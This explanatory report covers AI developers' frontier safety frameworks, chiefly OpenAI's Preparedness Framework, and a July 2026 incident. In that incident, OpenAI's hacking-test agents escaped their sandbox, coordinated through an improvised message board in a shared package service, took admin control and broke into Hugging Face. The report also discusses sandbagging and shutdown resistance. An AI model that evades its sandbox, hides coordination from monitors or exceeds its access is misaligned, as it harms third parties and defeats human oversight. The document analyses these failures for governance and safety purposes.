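# How AI Developers' Frontier Safety Frameworks Track Dangerous Capabilities, and What They Can Guarantee

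## What a frontier safety framework is and where it applies

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify severe risks from its most capable models, and what protections those models need. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm many people.

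Most frameworks have the same six parts. The developer picks risk domains, the areas where it thinks a model could do severe harm, usually including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Within each domain it describes capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which its ordinary precautions would no longer be enough. It runs tests, called evaluations, to see how close a model has come to a threshold. It lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or protecting its weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. The developer also sets out who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and how the framework itself can be amended.

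No law required the first frameworks, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Anthropic still describes its own as "a voluntary framework", which is only partly true.

### The if-then commitment

Thresholds and safeguards together form a conditional promise. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

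Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. A company that finds its model can do this must offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them, because a thief could retrain the model to stop refusing. A company that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

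Part of the appeal is that people can accept the same promise even if they disagree about when, or whether, a dangerous capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year also expects the protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive has agreed to little more than some testing.

It is hard to find out whether the "if" has come true. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. A team could have volunteers do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive, so as of 2024 most developers used something much easier, such as a set of biology questions. They reason that a model that fails the easy test would also fail to help a novice build a weapon. This works well until a model passes. The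 company then loses its evidence that the model is safe without gaining much evidence that it is dangerous, and has to use its judgment to decide what to do.

### The stages of building a model

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text and other data from a very large set of examples, which gives it general knowledge. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, and training adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well. Much of this happens in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that limits what the model can affect. The company then tests the model's capabilities, lets its own staff use it (internal deployment) and releases it to customers. In practice, these stages overlap. Testers often work on checkpoints, saved copies of a partly trained model, and staff may be using one version while the next is still in training.

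Safeguards are easiest to apply at release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found deployment safeguards in all of them. But safeguards at release mostly protect against misuse by customers. They don't stop a thief, who can take the weights as soon as they exist, or prevent harm that a model causes inside the company.

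Protection against theft therefore has to start during training. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model needed stronger security that was not yet ready, the company would monitor the abilities of any new model in pre-training and pause training if they reached the first model's level. Microsoft runs a quick check during pre-training, after it, and before deployment. OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and requires safeguards during development for models that reach Critical, whether or not it plans to release them.

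Frameworks have covered internal deployment less consistently. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) already stated that a developer unable to stop its model from helping with bioweapons should not deploy it even internally. OpenAI's framework covers agents that only its staff use if they are a substantial advance in capability. Google DeepMind's 2025 version promised a risk assessment for a model's first external deployment, with parts of the assessment done at other points in development. The gap remained in July 2026, when Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies, recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, not after.

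Reinforcement learning is the latest stage to get separate attention. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. One reason to require this is that a model in reinforcement learning is already taking actions, so it could do damage before anyone has tested the finished version.

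Developers also have to choose how often to retest. Google DeepMind initially chose to retest after every sixfold increase in training compute or every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), according to *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024). Anthropic's 2025 policy used a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements. These intervals are rules of thumb, and a model could cross a threshold between two tests, so the tests need to trigger a warning some way below the threshold.

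### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks. That score depends on the model and on the test set-up, including the wording of the prompts, the tools available, the computing time per task and any fine-tuning. The score that matters for safety is the highest that anyone could get from the model with any set-up available to them. Testers try only some of those set-ups, so the best score they measure can't exceed that maximum and may be well below it.

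The gap can be large for ordinary reasons. A model may refuse a dangerous task in testing but do it for a user who finds the right phrasing. It may fail without web search and succeed with it. Someone may write better scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its work) months after the test. Companies try to narrow the gap through elicitation, a deliberate effort to get the model's best performance. OpenAI's policy is to test at the highest settings, with the best scaffolding available at the time, on a version of the model that almost never refuses. METR quotes OpenAI's framework as treating any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

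Elicitation relies on the model performing as well as it can. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should minimise the risk of sandbagging in their evaluations.

A test score can also overstate a model's real skill, because the model may have memorised similar problems from its training data. The score sets a minimum only for performance on the test tasks, and any conclusion about weapons or cyberattacks requires a further inference.

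The usual remedy is to add a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests suggest a threshold is near. It is hard to say how wide the buffer should be, because nobody can measure the gap it is meant to cover.

### Where the idea came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023. In an explanation published on 26 September, it wrote that a good policy would cover the limits beyond which scaling up is unsafe, the protections in force, evaluation procedures, the response if a model exceeds the limits, and accountability for all of this. Anthropic had already adopted the first such policy on 19 September and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

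OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its beta framework, under which it would score each model from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. With safeguards applied, a model had to score medium or lower for release, and high or lower for further development. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm. It also described "early warning evaluations" to give notice before a model reached one of these levels.

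Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, recalled in February 2026 that frontier safety frameworks had three goals. The first was to press companies to get protections ready, since falling short of a standard they had publicly tied to safety would be embarrassing. The second was to try out practices that regulators might later adopt. The third was to build common knowledge about which AI risks were real and what might reduce them. By his account, a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal.

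The 2023 documents only partly support this. METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and it suggested an escape clause under which a developer facing reckless competitors might continue after exhausting other options, as long as it openly admitted that its scaling was no longer safe. But readiness to pause was one of METR's key components, and in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. Someone reading the policy in 2023 could reasonably have taken the pause to be its main purpose. Karnofsky was also writing as the leader of a rewrite that loosened that commitment, and he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

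### What twelve policies share

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had a framework. METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
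| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 |

The most common elements are the ones that require the least from a company. Elicitation is the rarest, although a reassuring test result means little without it.

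The counts can include elements that are present only in a weak form. METR credits OpenAI with conditions for halting deployment based on passages that let an internal advisory group find the safeguards insufficient, but the chief executive makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Exact numerical thresholds can also be lenient. To be deployed under xAI's policy, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which is fairly demanding, but it could be dishonest almost half the time on a test called MASK.

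The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still gives the best overall count of companies with published frameworks, "at least 12", which is more than double the number before 2025. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covered only nine companies, so it offers no new total, but it found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Mistral had both promised frameworks in Seoul by early 2025. METR's rows on halting may be out of date, because the index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

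### Five questions for any framework

Policies with the same headings can differ greatly, so it helps to ask the same questions about each policy and about each event that tests it.

1. What does the company track? Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common subjects. In December 2025 Meta's policy covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also took in manipulation and misalignment.
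2. When does it measure? A test just before release comes too late for a model that staff have been using for months.
3. What does crossing a threshold require? Meta's answer at its critical threshold, if it could not mitigate the risk, was to stop development. Google DeepMind's was to bring the risk down to an "appropriate level", which leaves the company to say what is appropriate.
4. Who decides? At OpenAI it is the chief executive or a delegate, at Naver the board or its risk committee, and at Cohere the chief scientist.
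5. Who can change the rule? At Anthropic the board approves changes after consulting a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The power gets regular use: in METR's *Published company policies* there are nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

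## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as written

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025 and was still using it in September 2026, when it first rated a model Critical. The last six of its 21 pages give examples of safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The beta had the same economic threshold but gave no number for casualties.

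At the time, OpenAI believed that none of its models could cause harm on that scale through biology or hacking, even without safeguards, but it expected this to change soon. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also gave a more practical reason for the rewrite. OpenAI was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up.

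### What OpenAI tracks

A dangerous ability becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures for every release the framework covers, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the model to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would reach the scale defined above.
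- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can stop it once it has begun.

The fixed date in the fourth criterion is useful because, if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, many small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any of them counting as new. The measurability criterion is harder to defend, because a risk can be severe even if nobody knows how to test for it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

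Three abilities meet all five criteria: helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. AI self-improvement means speeding up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

Five other capabilities are Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but does not systematically test for. They are long-range autonomy (carrying out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction), sandbagging, autonomous replication (a model surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI lists only "potential" responses to these. For sandbagging, testers would either find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautiously high score. For autonomous replication, OpenAI would make it a Tracked Category.

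OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to this second tier partly because the key design information is secret, so it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It dropped persuasion, one of the beta's four categories, from the framework, saying that many persuasion risks need a society-wide response and do not fit the definition of severe harm. It now addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of influence operations.

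Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society has to adapt to persuasive AI and that other parts of the company can handle work on moderately persuasive models. But he argues that no social response could cope with a model at the beta's Critical level, which could talk almost anyone into acting against their natural interests. The harm from such a model also seems to fit the definition of severe harm, since it could presumably get a lot of people killed. OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal obligations that has risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

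### High and Critical

A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a Critical model opens a new route with no ready precedent. In the cybersecurity definitions, a zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help when connected to suitable equipment |
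| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
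| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

None of these definitions includes a test score, and some depend on words of degree. Attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets count towards High and attacks on "hardened" ones towards Critical, but two experts could easily disagree about which kind of target a model had broken into. OpenAI acknowledges that the speed-up in AI research is a lagging indicator. By the time the company could confirm it, the model would have been accelerating research for months.

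In all three categories, a model rated High needs stronger security controls, such as strict limits on who can access it. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse before external release. For cybersecurity alone, it requires safeguards against misalignment (harm that the model causes on its own initiative) before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI explains that a model that is skilled at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get past the sandboxes and monitoring it uses to manage every other risk.

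AI Lab Watch, a project that follows AI companies' safety practices, welcomed this attention to internal use in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It called the new text much better than the single "extremely frustrating" sentence on alignment in the beta. But it objected that only cybersecurity triggers these safeguards, and it found the cybersecurity threshold worrying and the proposed protections against misalignment inadequate. The framework is slightly better than this criticism suggests, because under long-range autonomy it lists a misalignment report for any model that is High in any category, although only as one potential response.

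The framework's strictest requirement applies at Critical in all three categories. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI would write that standard itself, so it also controls when the halt ends. Version 2 gives examples of safeguards only for High.

### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process, and the board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

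The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair for renewable one-year terms, and may make decisions without the group. OpenAI writes that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board committee can ask for reports and review decisions, but releases do not require its approval.

Employees provide a weaker check. OpenAI must document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who overruled the group would therefore find it hard to hide this from employees. They can also report suspected violations of the framework.

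The same group reviews proposed changes to the framework itself, and the chief executive again decides. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but the review need not lead to any change.

### What "sufficiently minimize" asks for

Before OpenAI releases a High model, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. To judge this for each proposed release, staff list the plausible ways severe harm could happen, match each one to safeguards, and choose a measure and a pass mark for every safeguard. OpenAI does not say what probability of a catastrophe would be low enough, or how often a safeguard may fail.

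They then have to support at least one of several claims about each route to harm. Against malicious users, they can argue that the model will not help because it refuses and resists jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round refusals), that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that the people with access can be trusted. Against a misaligned model, they can argue that it cannot act alone, that its values are good, that it reliably follows instructions, that oversight would stop it, or that it lacks the access to do damage.

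Some of the suggested tests are demanding. A red team (people who attack a system to test it) could train a deliberately hostile agent and see whether the monitors detect it. In a "canary" test, the model tries to break weaker versions of the company's security controls. If it fails, that is some evidence the stronger controls will hold.

This is better than the beta, which had OpenAI rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards applied. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed. A model that refused every test question would have looked safe even if a single jailbreak could get past the refusals. AI Lab Watch also says version 2 reflects clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards relate.

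Its main objection is that OpenAI never states how confident it has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework does little to answer this. It requires every plausible known route to severe harm to be "sufficiently addressed", which repeats the word "sufficiently" without defining it. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability of catastrophe, so a maximum might have been a made-up number. But OpenAI could have set minimums for measures it already lists, such as how much effort an expert red team must spend to get past the refusals.

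### If a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI may change its requirements if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The justification is marginal risk, meaning how much one more model adds to an existing danger. If a terrorist can get the same help from an unguarded rival model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect fewer people.

OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It could then adjust the safeguards for that capability only if it judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledged the change publicly, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, with information to prove it. The announcement describes a rival that releases such a system, but the framework's wording is "develop or release", so a model the rival kept in-house might count too.

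Public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can see whether it has happened. The other two become easier to meet as the rival behaves worse. If a competitor has no safeguards, almost any safeguards OpenAI offers will compare well, and the more risk the competitor has created, the smaller OpenAI's added risk looks. OpenAI included the comparison with the rival's safeguards to avoid a race to the bottom. This should work between two companies with the same clause, since neither could adopt weaker safeguards than the other, but a third company without the clause could still lead both to weaken theirs.

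A rival's release can also affect a decision without OpenAI using this clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. It does this in every ordinary decision, and OpenAI does not have to acknowledge it publicly.

### One model from testing to release

Suppose OpenAI has trained a coding agent that is unusually good at finding software flaws and plans to sell access. The framework covers the agent because it covers every frontier model OpenAI intends to release. If the agent were only for staff and there was doubt about whether it was enough of an advance to be covered, the advisory group would decide. OpenAI would test an earlier checkpoint only if it forecast a severe risk before release.

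OpenAI must now run its automated tests. Suppose it has set a warning score of 60% on a set of hacking problems, and the agent scores 70%. Although OpenAI chose the problems and the warning score, it must include the result in a Capabilities Report and send the report to the advisory group.

The group must decide whether the agent is High by making a "holistic" judgement from all the evidence, not the 70% alone. It may ask for a deep dive, such as a trial in which human experts try to carry out attacks with the agent. If the agent breaks into a reasonably well-defended network from start to finish, it clearly meets the definition. If it needs human help at two steps out of ten, the group could justify either decision.

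If the group decides that the agent is High, OpenAI must have its stronger security controls in place, and it needs misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. OpenAI does not define "large-scale", so a few dozen engineers could arguably start using the agent before the misalignment safeguards are in place.

Before customers get access, staff write a Safeguards Report on the routes to harm, the protections against each one and the risk that remains. If the red team has found a jailbreak that takes an expert forty hours, for example, the group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose an alternative, such as limiting access to vetted security firms. Its recommendations should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

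The chief executive can now release the agent to everyone, even if the group has advised against it. The text is unclear about what would justify this. A High model "must" have sufficient safeguards, but the chief executive's powers include "accepting any residual risks". This may cover only the risk that remains once the safeguards are sufficient, or it may let the chief executive release a model without sufficient safeguards. The two readings differ little in practice, because the chief executive also makes the final decision on what is sufficient.

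If the release goes ahead, OpenAI has to publish the scope of its testing, its results, its reasons and some information about the safeguards, redacting where it thinks necessary. Independent testing happens only if OpenAI decides the release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

A stronger agent might have been rated Critical, and development would have had to stop. But the group can choose when to order a deep dive, even if the automated tests suggest that a model is at or near Critical. Training could therefore continue for some time before anyone made that finding.

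### Whether any of this is a guarantee

Coggins and colleagues tried to answer this systematically, with a method first developed to study how people use objects. An affordance is something an object makes possible for a particular person, as a football makes a game possible for people who have one and know how to play. The version the team used has six labels. "Demand" and "refuse" mean that the person has no choice about an action, "request", "encourage" and "discourage" mean that the person is pushed one way but can ignore it, and "allow" means that the action is simply possible. The team applied these labels to the framework's provisions for the chief executive, the advisory group and the board committee.

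They found no demands in the framework. In their reading, it requests some safety tests, encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" capabilities, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones. Of the 24 kinds of AI risk in a catalogue compiled at MIT, they found that the framework requests testing for parts of only three. The only provision they put at the top of their scale is a refusal, which stops the advisory group from blocking the chief executive. They conclude that the framework does not guarantee any risk mitigation.

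The framework's text supports the paper's conclusion, but one of the paper's arguments for it is too broad. The paper points out that the framework is materially "nothing more than a PDF file", but this is equally true of every other company's policy, so it cannot show that OpenAI's is weak. The argument also leaves out the law, an omission the paper lists among its limitations. Under California's Senate Bill 53, compliance is no longer voluntary.

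Their argument about who has the final say is much stronger. Version 2 requires testing for every covered model, safeguards for a High model, and a halt after a Critical finding. But each requirement depends on a judgement that the model is covered, High or Critical, or that its safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive can make all of these judgements, and the board may intervene but does not have to. A guarantee would need at least one rule that the chief executive could not waive.

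The finding about "medium" capabilities is weaker. OpenAI wrote that it deleted the low and medium levels because they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. The team treats this as encouragement to release medium models, but by their own definitions, the absence of a rule only permits release. OpenAI also sets High at the point where it thinks a meaningful increase in the risk of severe harm begins. Still, outsiders lost a rating that gave them some warning that a model was approaching High, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that a company should track risks long before they become problems.

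The study's claim that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board committee overseeing his decisions was already out of date. It cites OpenAI's announcement of the committee in May 2024. That September, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman was not among its members. He remained on the full board, which can reverse decisions. The team is right that the board has a poor record here, since it dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he was back within days.

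### The promised revision

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. There is no sign of such an update. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra, and repeated the version 2 definition. On 18 August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but it gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way.

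Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical and linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI had said only that it expected an update, so it did not break a commitment by going ahead without one. But an update could have set the missing Critical standard before the company needed it. Instead, OpenAI discussed the safeguards Astra required in the same post that announced the rating.

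It is also unclear how much the team behind this work has changed. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

There was still no sign of a version 3 in early December 2026, although OpenAI had published material that might go into one. In September, it wrote that it was working on a framework to codify safety documentation for training runs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model must now pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. The board committee oversees the decisions at each stage, and the Safety Advisory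 Group may review them.

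## The July 2026 escape of OpenAI models from a test environment

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, two of them escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do this. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The other, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved in the break-in, was a research model that only a few staff used and that OpenAI never meant to release.

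### What the sandboxes were for

The models were running as agents, with each copy working through a task step by step using tools such as a command line. OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists the risks it had in mind: uncontrolled internet traffic, visits to forbidden destinations, and network activity that nobody could trace to a particular model. It also wanted most agents to have no contact with each other.

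A completely sealed computer is not much use for programming, because most software depends on packages that other people wrote. OpenAI therefore let the sandboxes reach an internal service that fetched and stored packages. Many sandboxes shared this service.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off its classifiers, the automated filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking. Scores would have been far too low if the filters had blocked the attacks. OpenAI also let some agents reason for much longer than any customer could.

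This explains why the classifiers were off, but OpenAI had also left out other protections, including a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff. Such a monitor does not lower the model's score, so the test did not require leaving it out. OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on staff who used models for coding, and less on research.

### From the first signs to disclosure

| Date in 2026 | Event |
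|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. Others find such notes and add their own, and the service becomes an improvised message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet in a way OpenAI had not intended. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. |
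| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the package service. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to the ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the package service. OpenAI opens a security incident and rebuilds the service, which also wipes the message board. |
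| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet and have a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents are inside Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start shutting down the ExploitGym runs. |
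| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were behind the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly. |

According to the fuller account that OpenAI published later in August 2026, a team at the company saw part of the agents' activity in late May. A month later, the on-call responders knew that agents in a hacking test were using a message board, and they let the test continue. In this respect, the account is worse than The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) report from earlier in August that staff had not noticed the agents' behaviour for weeks.

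OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion into its systems about a week earlier. OpenAI connected the two incidents only while investigating its own alert.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Over the next six days, agents resumed attacking OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 19 July, the attackers included agents running on a third internal model, from the same family as Astra. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data.

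The shutdown also took longer than OpenAI first thought. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was off. They later found one more checkpoint and shut it down on 29 July.

### The failures OpenAI names

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes gaps in the safeguards and in the company's response. It also says that training had rewarded some of the same behaviors, such as looking for ways around a restriction.

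OpenAI had not applied its production safeguards to these tests. When customers use its models, the model gets standing instructions (a system prompt) to stay within bounds, and a second model can review risky actions before they run. The agents in ExploitGym had only a light, generic prompt and no second model to review their actions.

OpenAI also did not use its chain-of-thought monitors on the ExploitGym runs. These monitors read a model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, and OpenAI already used them on many of its large training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents. Without them, no automated monitor was checking some of its most capable hacking agents while their filters were off.

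OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the isolation also depended on the security of the shared package service that the sandbox could reach. Because many runs used the same service, agents that should have worked alone could also see traces of each other there.

The failure to act on early warnings is the hardest to excuse. When the package service crashed in July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They removed that access and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But the leaders in charge of the response did not grasp the importance of the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. They fixed the software and restarted the tests with the same models, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

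OpenAI says this kind of behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A security team looks for a vulnerability and fixes it, but may not ask why the models were looking for vulnerabilities or whether they will look for another.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote "should have", which accepts more blame. "Should have" is more accurate, because on 27 June the company had an alert, a correct explanation of where the activity came from, and staff who were considering whether to stop the run. OpenAI has since tightened its isolation, extended its monitoring and begun to rewrite its rules for escalating such alerts.

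### What the hindsight tests show

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using the production system prompt and the software that normally runs around the model could cut this rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI also ran its reviewing model on records of the incident and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run checked.

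These results suggest that existing, easy-to-apply measures would have helped a lot. But OpenAI calls the results preliminary in its technical report, and "can drop" may describe the best case. OpenAI does not say which model it tested, and it had restricted access to the one that led the attack. Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so if the reduction had carried over exactly, about 7 would still have joined, and it took only one agent to start the message board.

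OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. They first got in early on 11 July, so the alert would have come by early on 10 July. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used its findings from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching these particular behaviours. Monitors should do well on an incident their developers have just studied, so their success on this one is only weak evidence of how they would do on the next.

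An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's calculation shows when staff would have been paged, but on 27 June staff received an alert and did not stop the run.

### What the Preparedness Framework required

It is doubtful that OpenAI's framework required anything specific for the research model. If OpenAI never meant to release the model, version 2 of the framework covered it only if it was a substantial advance in capability.

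OpenAI's descriptions of the model make it harder to tell whether the framework covered it. On 21 July, OpenAI described "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol, which sounds like something the framework would cover. A week later, it wrote that the model was an internal research prototype and had never been intended for release. In August, it added that the model was comparable in scale to Sol. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to decide doubtful cases, but OpenAI's August accounts do not mention a decision on this one.

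If the framework did cover the model, and OpenAI had rated it High for cybersecurity, the framework would have required safeguards against misalignment before any "large-scale" internal deployment. Only a few people used the model, but the July tests were large by number of agents, with tens of thousands launched across several models. The framework does not settle which measure of scale applies, or whether a test counts as a deployment at all, so OpenAI could have argued that the requirement did not apply.

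OpenAI had written this requirement with such escapes in mind, but made it depend on a High rating. The escape happened during testing on ExploitGym, which is one of the tests that help to establish how capable a model is.

Every policy based on capability thresholds has this problem. If safeguards depend on a test result, the developer needs some other basis for choosing the safeguards used during the test. One solution is to assume that each new model is at least as dangerous as the most dangerous one so far, and to secure the test accordingly.

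If the research model was Critical, OpenAI would have had to halt development. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that some AI safety experts thought the incident showed that OpenAI's models had reached this level. OpenAI concluded in August that agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is very close to the part of the Critical definition about new attacks on hardened targets.

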